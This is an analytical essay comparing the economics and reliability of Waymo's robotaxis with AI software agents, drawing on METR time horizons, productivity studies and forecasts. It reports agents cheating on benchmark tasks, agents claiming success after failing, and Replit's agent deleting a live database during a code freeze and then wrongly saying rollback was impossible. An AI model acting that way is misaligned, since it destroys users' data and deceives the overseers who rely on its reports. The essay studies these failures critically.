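Much of the cost of Waymo's Ojai van is the tariff, as the title of Carscoops' *Google’s Waymo Is Paying 127.5% Tariffs To Fill Its Robotaxi Fleet* (2026) suggests. 凤凰网's *关税高达127.5%也划算！谷歌Waymo自动驾驶公司已买3200辆中国汽车* (2026) puts each van's customs value at about $38,000, the tariff at about $48,500, and Waymo's driving system at about $25,000. The total is roughly $112,000, or $63,000 without the tariff.

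Other estimates are close. Herger gives $98,000 to $115,000. The Next Web's *Waymo’s new Ojai robotaxi is cheaper to build, harder to break* puts the saving over the Jaguar at about $75,000, which implies a cost near $125,000. Electrek reports that Waymo wants to get the cost of the driving hardware below $20,000.

The Tesla and Baidu figures are less reliable because they come from the companies and outsiders can't check them. A cheap car doesn't guarantee a large service, and Tesla's is still far smaller than Waymo's.

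### When does a car pay for itself?

Karpathy told Patel in 2025 that Waymo had so few cars because they were "not economical". Waymo doesn't publish the cost of running a car, but a rough calculation is possible.

Suppose a car gives 16 rides a day at $18 each. The price-comparison company Obi found an average of about $20 in San Francisco in 2025. Waymo's California rides averaged 4.25 miles in the third quarter of 2026, but 47.9% of its miles there had no rider aboard, according to Hubbard. At that rate, each ride takes about 8.2 miles of driving, so the car covers about 130 miles a day.

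| Daily cost | Assumption | Ojai | Jaguar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | $110,000 or $200,000, spread over five years | $60 | $110 |
| Electricity | 10 cents a mile | $13 | $13 |
| Repairs and tires | 10 cents a mile | $13 | $13 |
| Insurance and crash claims | 18 cents a mile | $23 | $23 |
| Depot | An hour of cleaning and charging work at $30, plus $20 for space | $50 | $50 |
| Remote assistance | One agent at $25 an hour for every 43 cars | $14 | $14 |
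| Total | | $173 | $223 |

On these assumptions the car takes in $288 a day, so either model covers its own costs. The Ojai breaks even at just over eight rides a day and the Jaguar at about 12. If competition cut the fare to $12, the Ojai would need 14 rides and the Jaguar nearly 20, which is more than it gets. A $30,000 car would need only nine at that fare, so a cheaper vehicle matters most when competition drives fares down.

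The table leaves out the main expenses, which are interest, engineers, mapping and the cost of opening in new cities. Alphabet's "Other Bets" division, which includes Waymo, lost $7.51 billion in 2025, according to Parameter's *Waymo Deploys Next Gen Robotaxis as Company Targets One Million Weekly Rides* (2026). If half of that loss was Waymo's, the company would need about 90,000 more Ojai vans, each earning a surplus of $115 a day, to cover it. So Karpathy was probably right about the business as a whole, even if each new car now earns more than it costs.

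A new car also needs new passengers. Waymo's California mileage rose 18% in the third quarter of 2026, even though its rides fell slightly. Hubbard suggests that the fleet may have grown faster than demand, though preparing to serve new areas and pausing freeway driving over the summer could also explain the empty miles.

### How fast the fleet has grown

| Date | Cars | Paid rides a week | Rides per car per day |
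|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | About 700 | 100,000 | 20 |
| Spring 2025 | About 1,500 | 250,000 | 24 |
| February 2026 | About 3,000 | 400,000 | 19 |
| Autumn 2026 | 4,488 | Over 500,000 | At least 16 |

Over this period the fleet grew about 2.3-fold a year and weekly rides grew at least 2.1-fold. The last row understates how busy the cars are, because "over 500,000" is a minimum and some of the 4,488 cars may not have been in service yet. Judging by the size of Waymo's recalls, fleet growth has slowed to about 46% over the past year.

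Waymo has to add about 1,150 cars a month to reach its target of 20,000 by the end of 2027, but it has been importing about 300 Zeekrs a month. Money is probably not the obstacle. The additional cars would cost $1.7 billion at $110,000 each, and Dimauro reports that Waymo will draw on the $5 billion it borrowed in October. Hyundai, the other supplier, says it will make "tens of thousands" of robotaxis for Waymo (Stumpf, 2026, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*), but few of them have appeared on the road so far.

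Stumpf points out that somebody also has to vacuum the cars and plug them in. This costs more per car where the fleet is small, because a depot crew for 40 cars can't be much smaller than one for 80. On September 1, Waymo had more than 1,200 cars in the San Francisco area but only dozens each in Denver, San Diego and Tampa, according to figures Herger reproduces.

### Copying a model

Waymo's driving software is easy to copy too. The company can send a new version to its whole fleet within days, but adding a vehicle takes time and money. Karpathy told Patel that bits are "a million times easier" than anything physical, and developers can spread the cost of training an AI model over all its copies.

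ChatGPT shows how quickly software can spread. OpenAI released it in November 2022, and a year later it had 100 million weekly users. It had over 800 million in October 2025, according to Tech.eu's *ChatGPT has more than 800 million weekly active users, says Altman*. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion users across its products in September 2026. Nearly all of these users already had a phone or computer.

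That is an increase of about 50% in the last year, hardly faster than the growth of Waymo's fleet. But ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users within a year of its release, while Waymo had fewer than 5,000 cars six years after opening its driverless service to the public.

However, counting users exaggerates how much work the software does. *AI as Normal Technology* cites a finding that 40% of US adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. Those shares must have risen since, but asking a chatbot for something like a recipe is still different from delegating a job to an agent.

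Each working agent also needs computing capacity. In a passage that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, quotes in his newsletter, Patel implies that an H100, a common AI chip, rents for about $17,000 a year. That is close to the $22,000 a year that the Ojai costs in the calculation above. But a data center can use the same chips to serve many customers at once, wherever they live, and a customer can rent capacity for just ten minutes.

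Patel expects computing to get more expensive as models improve. If one H100 could run a software engineer as good as a human, he argues, it should rent for over $250,000 a year, because that is roughly what such engineers earn. An additional agent would then take seconds to start but cost about as much as an employee. The high price would last only until chipmakers could increase supply, which could take years if they couldn't build factories fast enough.

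The buyer of a software agent also has work to do. The owner of an online shop, for example, has to decide whether the agent may see customers' card details. A hospital or bank might spend months on a decision like that. Someone also has to tell the agent things that nobody wrote down, such as which old discount codes the shop still honors, and then check the result.

### Seventeen times the code, 30% more releases

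*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) has the best measurement of what happens after that. It covers more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, from 2022 to 2026. It compares each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, when fewer people used such tools.

The developers used up to three kinds of tool: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the programmer, and agents that work alone until they finish a task. The table gives the combined effect of adopting all three.

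| What the developers produced | Compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times as many |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Commits rose by 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. Demirer told MIT Sloan that programmers describe doing a day's work in minutes. Releases can still grow more slowly than commits because, once the code is written, people have to review the changes, combine them and decide when the product is ready.

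Demirer and colleagues estimate how well AI output can substitute for human effort at each stage, and get an elasticity of 0.25. At 0 the two would be useful only in fixed proportions, and at any value below 1, more AI output alone can raise production only so far. As an illustration, take a single stage in which AI output *A* and human effort *H* count equally and both start at 1. An elasticity of 0.25 then gives

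output = ((*A*⁻³ + *H*⁻³) / 2)^(−1/3).

If *A* rises to 2.8 and *H* stays at 1, total output rises by 24%. Even unlimited AI output would raise the total by only 26%. But if *A* rises to 2.8 and better tools also double what each reviewer can get through, total output reaches about 2.3 times its starting level. In this model, years of progress in writing code add little to total output until review speeds up, and then output jumps.

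More releases don't necessarily mean more useful software, either. The team looked at four app marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's, and found more new apps but no increase in how much people used new apps in their first three months. The extra apps may be poor, or people may not have found them yet.

The study could understate the gains. It doesn't cover software that companies build for internal use, where agents may be doing a lot of work. It also counts each release as one, whether it contains two new features or twenty. And the paper is from May 2026, so it can't measure the effect of agents that came out in the months after that.

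### Do organizations set the pace?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor would expect a result like this. In their 2025 essay, they argued that a technology affects the economy only as fast as people and organizations change how they work. Their main precedent is electricity. Factory owners gained little by replacing a steam engine with an electric motor until they had rearranged the whole factory around electric power, which took decades.

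Readers sometimes took "normal" to mean unimpressive. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) replied in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that it doesn't mean mundane or predictable. By November 2026 they were putting more emphasis on AI's power. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call advanced AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, but still think human and organizational change will determine how fast society changes.

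They also treat the obstacles as problems to work on. If AI designs drugs faster but clinical trials still take years, they want to know whether the trials can safely be sped up. They cite resistance to self-driving cars, despite the cars' safety record, as an example of protecting the status quo for its own sake.

The opposing view is that adoption is slow mostly because of what the models can't do. Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, dismisses the slow-diffusion explanation as "cope". He quotes the AI researcher Steven Byrnes, who asks how skilled, enterprising immigrants find a place in a new economy so quickly. They don't wait for employers to redesign the workplace around them, and an equally capable agent could read the company's files, ask colleagues questions and connect itself to the payment system.

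This is a good reply to the electricity example, because a motor couldn't rearrange the factory, but it is a weaker reply when the obstacle is permission. An excellent foreign doctor may still spend years getting a license, and an agent can write the software that links it to a hospital's records but can't authorize itself to read them. Employers also know roughly what to expect from a human recruit and can hold that person responsible.

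The GitHub figures don't settle the argument. Human review may be slow because companies haven't changed their habits, as Narayanan and Kapoor would say, or because the agents' code still needs so much checking, as Patel would say. If Patel is right, releases should start to catch up with commits as agents become more reliable, even if companies don't reorganize much.

Agents could also spread through new companies faster than existing ones adapt. Someone who opens an online shop today can give agents most of the work from the start and has no existing staff to retrain. Established retailers would then have to change or lose customers. Hospitals and government offices face much less of that pressure, since a start-up can't easily replace them.

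## Are software agents becoming reliable faster than cars did?

Agents will need less checking once they make fewer mistakes. The best-known measure of their progress is the time horizon, which METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, introduced in March 2025. An agent's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a stated probability, measured by how long the task takes a human.

### How METR measures a time horizon

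METR gives each agent more than a hundred tasks in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity, and pays skilled people to do most of the same tasks as fast as they can. One task, speeding up a Python program by moving its work to a graphics chip, takes a specialist about eight hours, according to the engineering blog emptysqua.re. METR then fits a curve that predicts an agent's chance of success from the time a person would need, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the agent's predicted chance of success is 50%, and the 80% horizon is the shorter length at which it is 80%.

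A 16-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, and agents usually finish much sooner. An agent with that horizon couldn't necessarily do two days of an employee's job, because METR's tasks come with clear instructions and the people it timed were new to the project.

In August 2025 GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, according to figures collected at the time in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025). By October 2026 the highest figures were 16 hours or more at 50% and 3 to 4 hours at 80%, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. METR's tests had too few long tasks to measure horizons above 16 hours reliably.

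*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported results from a harder set of tasks. GPT-6 Astra could complete tasks that take a person about a work week, and the length of tasks that models could complete was doubling every 3.6 months, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026). *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) had found a slower rate, with a doubling every seven months since 2019. A fit to METR's older tasks, for models since 2023, gives a doubling time of 129 days, or about 4.2 months.

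The highest of these numbers are rough. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Most of the human completion times in the new task set are also estimates. Some agents cheat, and Metavert reports that on tasks longer than eight hours, reviewers rejected at least 16% of the runs that had been scored as successes.

### What higher reliability costs

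A 50% chance of success isn't much use to a shop that wants to leave an agent alone with its checkout page. The philosopher Toby Ord suggested a simple way to work out how much shorter the task must be for the agent to be dependable. Suppose the agent has the same small chance of making a fatal mistake in every minute of a task. If its 50% horizon is *H*, its chance of completing a task of length *t* is then 2^(−*t*/*H*), and the longest task it completes with probability *p* is

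*t* = *H* × ln(1/*p*) / ln 2.

METR's own curve has a different shape, with the odds of failure rising by a factor of about 1.8 each time the task doubles in length, judging by the average slope in METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025). The table applies both curves to an agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours.

| Chance of success | Longest task, Ord's model | Longest task, METR's average curve |
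|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours | 16 hours |
| 80% | About 5 hours | About 3 hours |
| 90% | About 2.5 hours | 76 minutes |
| 99% | 14 minutes | 5 minutes |
| 99.9% | 83 seconds | 20 seconds |

By either calculation, an agent that succeeds half the time on two-day tasks can be trusted to succeed 99% of the time only on tasks of a few minutes. METR's figures for 80% reliability look closer to its own curve than to Ord's, but this is partly because METR calculates them from a curve of the same kind.

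The bottom two rows are extrapolations. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could ruin the result. For example, if 2% of the tasks were impossible, even a perfect agent could not reach 99%.

### Do agents fail at a constant rate?

Repeated attempts at the same task are a better test of Ord's model. If the model were exactly right, each attempt at a task as long as an agent's 50% horizon would be like a coin toss, and six attempts would all end the same way only about 3% of the time. But METR found that GPT-5, when given tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Tasks of the same length evidently differ a lot in how hard they are for an agent.

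Length also matters less for some tasks than the model assumes. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed results for 26 AI models on 228 tasks. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were barely harder for the models. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rose steadily with length. So an agent whose horizon grows from 3 minutes to 30 has improved much less than one that goes from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both horizons grew tenfold. The leading models passed 30 minutes some time ago, so this effect can't explain the recent growth in their horizons.

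Retries are a more useful departure from the model, because a failed agent can start again when a program can check the result. If each attempt had an independent 50% chance of success, at least one of seven attempts would succeed 99% of the time. But retries don't help with tasks the agent always fails. Given GPT-5's mix of results, a perfect checker and unlimited attempts would raise its success rate from about half to about two-thirds.

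An agent can also notice a mistake and fix it before it spoils the task. If the agent in the table fixed nine in ten of the mistakes that now make it fail, its horizons in Ord's model would be ten times as long, with the 99% horizon rising from 14 minutes to more than two hours. Kwa and colleagues attribute much of the growth in horizons to agents becoming more reliable and better at adapting to mistakes. That is encouraging, because compounding mistakes were a serious problem for cars that learned by copying human drivers.

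### The same yardstick for cars

METR also estimated that Tesla's Full Self-Driving was improving at about 0.6 doublings a year, or one every 20 months. Software agents are improving nearly five times as fast, with one doubling every 129 days.

In Ord's model, a tenfold longer horizon cuts failures on short tasks to a tenth, which adds one nine of reliability. A tenfold increase takes 3.3 doublings, so at these rates agents would need about 14 months per nine and Tesla's system about five and a half years. Karpathy recalled faster progress at Tesla, with two or three nines in his five years there. Waymo once improved much faster than Tesla's system. The fourfold drop in its test cars' disengagements in a single year amounts to a doubling every six months, about the same as the agents' long-run pace.

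The comparison favors the agents, because the Tesla data came from real roads and all of METR's other data came from benchmarks. METR acknowledges that benchmark tasks are nearly always cheap to run and score, which makes them easier to train on than real work. In 2025 it found that time horizons for operating websites and desktop programs were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software and reasoning tasks, though they were growing about as fast. An agent that clicks through a supplier's website may therefore be well behind one that edits a shop's code.

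### The same task five times

An agent's average success rate can rise while its behavior stays erratic. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measured success and consistency separately for 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used 165 general assistant tasks from the GAIA benchmark and 26 airline customer-service tasks from the τ-bench benchmark.

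Each agent attempted every task five times. If it succeeded in a share *p* of its attempts, it scored (2*p* − 1)² for consistency on that task. Five successes or five failures score 1, while four successes score 0.36. An agent that always passes the same half of the tasks therefore scores 1, while an agent with a 50% chance of passing each attempt averages about 0.2, even though both have an average success rate of 50%. A business could work with the first agent by learning which tasks to give it.

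The team also reworded the instructions, made tools fail a fifth of the time, and asked each agent how confident it was in its answer. Overall reliability improved only slightly over 24 months of releases. It improved moderately on customer service tasks and barely on GAIA's more open-ended tasks. Most models handled tool failures well, but many did worse when the wording changed and the meaning didn't, as with "end my plan" in place of "cancel my subscription".

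This flat line is compatible with METR's steep one because an agent that fails every time is perfectly consistent. A model that goes from never solving a task to sometimes solving it therefore becomes more useful but less consistent. The study also used only two benchmarks, with one agent setup for each, and the strongest models of late 2026 came out too late to be included. But consistency matters a great deal to anyone who wants to stop checking an agent's work. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent that succeeds 90% of the time and fails unpredictably may be a good assistant but unacceptable without supervision.

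Agents would be easier to rely on if they could predict their own failures. Newer models' stated confidence matches their average success rate better than older models' did. On GAIA, though, it has become no better at separating their right answers from their wrong ones, and for some recent models it is worse. By Ord's arithmetic, an agent with a 16-hour horizon fails on about 4% of tasks that take a person an hour. Waymo's cars get remote help at roughly the same rate on rides in California, but the car usually requests that help, while an agent that has failed may report that it has finished.

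### Large rewrites and small judgments

Some of the work agents do is astonishing by the standards of 2025. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Jarred Sumner (July 2026) describes translating Bun, a program of about 535,000 lines, into the programming language Rust in 11 days, with one engineer supervising Claude. GitHub rebuilt the software that runs its coding agent, producing more than 800,000 lines in about three and a half months. The engineer who led most of that work estimated it would once have taken a whole team a year or two, according to *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, November 2026).

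Yet the same generation of models failed a test that looks much less demanding. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks drawn from the work of the research group Epoch AI. Graders marked the results by hand against the standard Epoch expects of its employees, and no model met it on any task. The models often reused existing ideas, stopped at their first attempt and had trouble identifying the key findings.

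Ordinary programming falls somewhere in between. The coding company Cognition (October 2026) built *FrontierCode 2.0* to test whether a project's maintainers would accept an agent's changes. The best score in the comparison Anthropic (November 2026) published in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* was 49.1%.

An agent rewriting a program has an unusually clear target, because the new program should do whatever the old one did. Engineers can run both on the same inputs, and the agent can keep working until the outputs match. No similar test exists for deciding which finding belongs at the top of a report.

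An automatic check also speeds up training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a problem many times, and training strengthens whatever led to success. A program can grade a million attempts at a mathematics problem or coding task, but it can't easily grade a choice of research direction, which may take a year to prove right or wrong. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives this as the reason AI has improved faster at coding and mathematics than at work that needs judgment.

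METR's November update included some of that work. Models had to design new tests of AI for METR's researchers, who found none of the designs useful. Faisal adds that Claude Opus 5.5 was graded "borderline above the bar", while a year earlier every model had been clearly below it. So judgment is improving too, but there are too few such tasks to calculate a doubling time.

Self-checking is weakest in the same places. In Hong's test, the models preferred their own output to better work by people, and an agent with that bias can retry many times and still submit the wrong version.

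### Records from inside OpenAI and Google

AI companies are starting to publish how well agents do on jobs their own staff assign. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a November post, has some of the most detailed figures. OpenAI's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help, and 79% of checks on training runs. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that they failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference, which means running a trained model.

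The writer and investor Ramez Naam used such data to criticize the popular charts in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026). He calculates that the real-work horizon at 80% success is about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and nine minutes at Google. He puts extrapolations of METR's trend at 33 and 41 times the companies' figures. Other people made those extrapolations, for newer models, so METR itself didn't make an error of that size.

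OpenAI's agents complete nearly half of tasks lasting a few hours. Ord's model would predict an 80% horizon of roughly 50 minutes from that success rate. The measured horizon is much shorter, which suggests that many short jobs fail for reasons unrelated to length, such as the agent not being told something everyone in the office knows. The gap is too large to dismiss, although some of the jobs may have been impossible. If a fifth of employees' requests were, even a perfect agent would barely reach 80% on tasks of any length.

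### A geofence for an agent

A company can respond to this unevenness as robotaxi operators did, by narrowing the job. The owner of an online shop might let an agent issue refunds of up to $50 on orders from the past month and send everything else to a person. Based on OpenAI's figures, a boundary in its own research could go between training-run checks and complex inference tasks. An agent that gets 79% of the checks right is close to being useful with light supervision, but one that fails three-quarters of the inference tasks is not.

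Limits on what an agent can do have to be enforced outside the model. Rabanser and colleagues mention an AI assistant from the company Replit that deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it. An agent may misread or ignore an instruction, but without the database's password it can't log in and delete the database, much as a robotaxi's software won't plan a route beyond the edge of its map.

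Testing an agent on a narrow job takes far less time and equipment than testing a self-driving car. By Kalra and Paddock's formula, the shop needs about 300 runs without a failure to be 95% confident that the agent succeeds more than 99% of the time. It could do those runs overnight on a copy of its system, though the result holds only if the test orders resemble real ones. Waymo needed years of driving and a fleet of cars to gather comparable evidence.

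But limiting a system's job doesn't prevent mistakes within that job, as Waymo found with school buses. In the airline tests, the most common rule violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount. An agent that handles only refunds would still make that mistake, and the $50 limit would only cap the cost of each mistake.

Narrowing an agent's job also gives up some of what made agents attractive. A refund agent isn't the general employee that Karpathy had in mind, but it can still be profitable. Its owner can raise the refund limit to $100 in a few seconds, without mapping streets as a self-driving car company might. That makes it tempting to raise the limit without running another 300 tests, which nobody requires.

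### Scoring the forecasts

In the table, "too early" means the forecast date fell before the event, and "too late" means it fell after.

| Who and when | Forecast | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman, OpenAI, January 2025 | The first agents may "join the workforce" in 2025 and materially change companies' output | Many companies used agents, but he didn't say how much change would count | Too vague |
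| Dario Amodei, Anthropic, March 2025 | AI would write 90% of code in three to six months and essentially all of it in twelve | Roughly true of some heavy users, but not of programmers generally | Too early |
| *AI 2027*, April 2025 | 85% on a standard coding benchmark by the end of August 2025 | About 75% that month | Too early |
| *AI 2027*, April 2025 | AI would greatly speed up AI research during 2026 and 2027 | About five months ahead of the scenario in November 2026, by its authors' reckoning | Too late so far, if the estimate is right |
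| OpenAI, autumn 2025 | An automated research intern by September 2026 | OpenAI says it met the goal | Hard to score |
| Karpathy, October 2025 | About a decade until agents work like employees | Not due until about 2035 | Open |
| Ajeya Cotra, January 2026 | A 50% horizon of about 24 hours by the end of 2026 | About a work week by November | Too late |

Amodei's forecast was closer to being right than it sounds. The heaviest AI users in Demirer and colleagues' GitHub study increased their output 17-fold. If they typed as much code as before, AI wrote about 94% of their total. But that estimate covers only keen adopters, and the study dates from May 2026, eight months after his first deadline.

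*AI 2027* is a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues in which AI takes over AI research and soon surpasses people at nearly everything. Its timeline looked too fast at first. In August 2025, a commenter on tdo's posts noted that the scenario's curve put the 80% horizon at four hours by the end of that year, while GPT-5's was then 25 minutes. METR didn't report a figure near four hours until 2026.

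Then METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI accounted for most of the speed-up. It would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) concluded that their scenario was out of date, and they now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. Their conclusion depends on METR's estimate, which outsiders can't check because the study was heavily redacted. Naam thinks the records from OpenAI and Google are evidence against their conclusion.

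OpenAI's definition of an intern made its goal easy to meet. An earlier post with the same title, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), from September, defines the intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It sets no required success rate. Two months later, the company's agents were finishing fewer than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks on their own, which is consistent with the definition. OpenAI's next goal, an automated AI researcher by March 2028, will need a stricter test.

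These forecasts missed in both directions, unlike the famous ones about cars. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, had given a 20% chance to horizons above about 40 hours by the end of the year, but by March she thought her forecast was much too conservative. Others had expected faster progress than occurred. ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, recalled reasonable arguments that horizons might reach eight hours by August 2025, more than three times GPT-5's horizon. Cotra was forecasting a benchmark, whereas Altman and Amodei were forecasting what would happen in workplaces. The gap between the two is similar to the gap between a car's performance on a demonstration route and its value as a taxi.

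Karpathy now sounds more optimistic about agents, though his predicted date has changed less. In January 2026 he wrote that he had gone from doing most of his programming by hand in November to leaving about 80% of it to agents in December. The next month he wrote that coding agents basically hadn't worked before December and basically did now. For programming, at least, his October 2025 estimate of a decade seems to have been too pessimistic. However, his standard was an employee or intern, and Hong's test comes close to that. If a model meets Epoch's standard across most of its work in the next year or two, Karpathy's estimate will have been far too long.

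## Are a software agent's mistakes cheaper and easier to undo?

An agent that often fails can still be worth using if its mistakes are minor. This was Patel's first reason for thinking agents might have an easier time than self-driving cars. But the claim that software mistakes are minor combines four separate questions: how much harm a mistake does, whether anyone can reverse it, how soon somebody notices, and who bears the harm. The table compares some mistakes an online shop's agent might make with a car crash.

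| Mistake | Size of the harm | Can anyone reverse it? | When somebody notices | Who bears it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A code change fails a test | A few minutes of computing | Yes | At once | The shop |
| A bad change reaches the checkout page | Lost sales | The code, but not the lost sales | Minutes to days | The shop and its customers |
| The agent deletes the order database | Possibly the whole business | Only if a backup survives | Usually within minutes | The shop and anyone waiting for an order |
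| The agent exposes customers' records | Small to enormous | No | Sometimes months later | Mostly the customers |
| The agent pays the wrong supplier | The amount paid | Sometimes, if the recipient or bank cooperates | When someone checks the accounts | The shop at first |
| A car crashes | Anything from a dent to several deaths | The dent, but not the deaths | At once | Passengers and strangers |

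A crash can do the worst harm to any one person, but everyone knows it has happened. A leak can continue unnoticed for months because the shop keeps running normally. The harm from a deleted database depends mostly on how well it was backed up beforehand.

### When one mistake in 20 is better than one in 10,000

Suppose a shop's owner has two agents, and each saves $30 of an employee's time per task. The first fixes small layout faults on the website and gets one task in 20 wrong. An employee spots each mistake and fixes it, which costs $100. Mistakes cost an average of $5 per task, so the owner gains an average of $25.

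The second agent controls which employees and outside companies can see customers' records. It makes a mistake once in 10,000 tasks, 1/500 as often as the first agent. But each mistake exposes the records of 100,000 customers and does $1 million of damage, an average of $100 per task. After subtracting the $30 saving, the average net loss is $70 per task.

In general, an agent is worth using if *b* > *p* × *c*, where *b* is the benefit of each task, *p* is the chance of a mistake and *c* is the average cost of a mistake. The first agent could get almost 30% of its tasks wrong and still be worth using, but the second would have to make fewer than one mistake in about 33,000 tasks.

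The owner could easily misjudge the second agent. If it does 1,000 tasks a year, it has a 90% chance of making no mistakes in its first year, in which case the owner would see $30,000 in savings and no problems.

The owner might also keep using the agent after doing the calculation correctly. If the shop pays only $200,000 of the $1 million and its customers bear the rest, mistakes cost the shop an average of $20 per task, and it still makes a profit of $10 per task.

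### Why most mistakes in software cost little

Programmers have spent decades developing ways to limit the damage from mistakes. Version control keeps a record of every change to a program, so the owner of an online shop can restore yesterday's checkout page within minutes. An agent can also work on a test copy of the site, where its mistakes don't affect customers.

If the change passes its tests, the shop can release it in stages. Suppose the shop takes $1,000 an hour and a fault in the new version blocks payments for an hour. The shop would lose $1,000 in sales if every customer had the new version, but only $10 if 1% did. Car companies also test new software in simulators and release it in stages, but they can't undo an injury.

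Most actions that agents take also seem to be reversible. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined a random sample of 998,481 actions by agents using the company's models. It judged only 0.8% of them, such as sending an email to a customer, to be irreversible. About 80% came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as limited permissions, and 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way.

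These figures are rough, because Anthropic's model Claude classified the actions and saw each one separately. Claude sometimes detected a person who wasn't there, so 73% is an upper bound, though some customers may have people check the work later, where Anthropic can't see it. Some of the riskiest actions were probably tests with no real consequences.

The 0.8% figure is also less reassuring because an agent may take many actions to finish a task, so the share of tasks that include an irreversible action could be far higher. If each action independently had a 0.8% chance of being irreversible, a task with 100 actions would have a 55% chance of including at least one. In practice, irreversible actions aren't spread evenly, since some agents email customers all day and others never do. Most irreversible actions also aren't mistakes.

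We can also judge how much trouble mistakes cause by looking at what happens when a company starts using agents heavily. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer told them in June 2025 to double their output with AI. By April 2026, the average developer was submitting 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025. He, Agarwal and colleagues attribute at least a 1.5-fold increase to AI, but they can't tell how much of the remaining growth also came from it.

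Reverts, which undo earlier changes, fell slightly as a share of all changes. Developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. So the company got about twice as many changes without an obvious drop in quality, which is good evidence that agents' mistakes can be manageable.

The steady share of changes reverted is weaker evidence that the mistakes were harmless. The same share of a larger number of changes means more reverts, and He and colleagues estimate that reverts per developer rose about 1.4-fold. Bug fixes rose 2.6-fold, faster than changes overall, and nobody could tell whether they fixed old faults or new ones that AI had introduced. Reverts also count only mistakes that somebody noticed. They would not include a security hole that no one has found yet, or a service failure that developers fixed without a revert.

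### How bad can a software mistake get?

Karpathy told Patel that a self-driving car might injure someone or do worse, but that in software "it's almost unbounded how terrible something could be." He made an exception for much of "vibe coding", in which people describe a program to an AI model and mostly leave the code to it. A crash in a homemade recipe app, for example, affects only the person who made it.

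Patel's objection is about typical mistakes and Karpathy's reply is about the worst ones, so both could be right. Most faults in a shop's software do less damage than a crash, but one fault in software that many hospitals or banks use could hurt far more people than a crash could. Rare disasters can outweigh thousands of minor mistakes, as they do for the second agent in the example.

A data leak is especially hard to undo. The shop can fix the security hole and customers can change their passwords, but they can't change their dates of birth or medical histories. Version control can restore the old code, but it can't retrieve the stolen data.

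When an agent makes the same mistake for many companies, the mistake may take much longer to undo than to make. In July 2024, CrowdStrike withdrew a faulty update within 90 minutes, but many of the computers that had already crashed couldn't download the correction, so technicians had to repair them by hand.

### Two deleted databases

In July 2025, Replit's agent deleted a live database belonging to the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin, who was trying out the agent. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, according to Fortune (2025). Lemkin had declared a code freeze, so the agent was not supposed to change anything. The agent later produced a message calling the deletion "a catastrophic failure on my part."

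The agent also told Lemkin that he couldn't recover the data by rolling the system back to an earlier state. He tried anyway, and "the rollback did work," he wrote in a post that LatestLY reproduced. The Stack points out that Replit's documentation had said rollbacks covered database changes. The deletion was reversible, but Lemkin might have lost the data for good if he had believed the agent.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. The company began automatically separating the databases that developers experiment on from the ones customers use, so an agent that ignored a code freeze would destroy only test data. It also improved rollbacks and started work on a mode in which the agent can only plan and chat.

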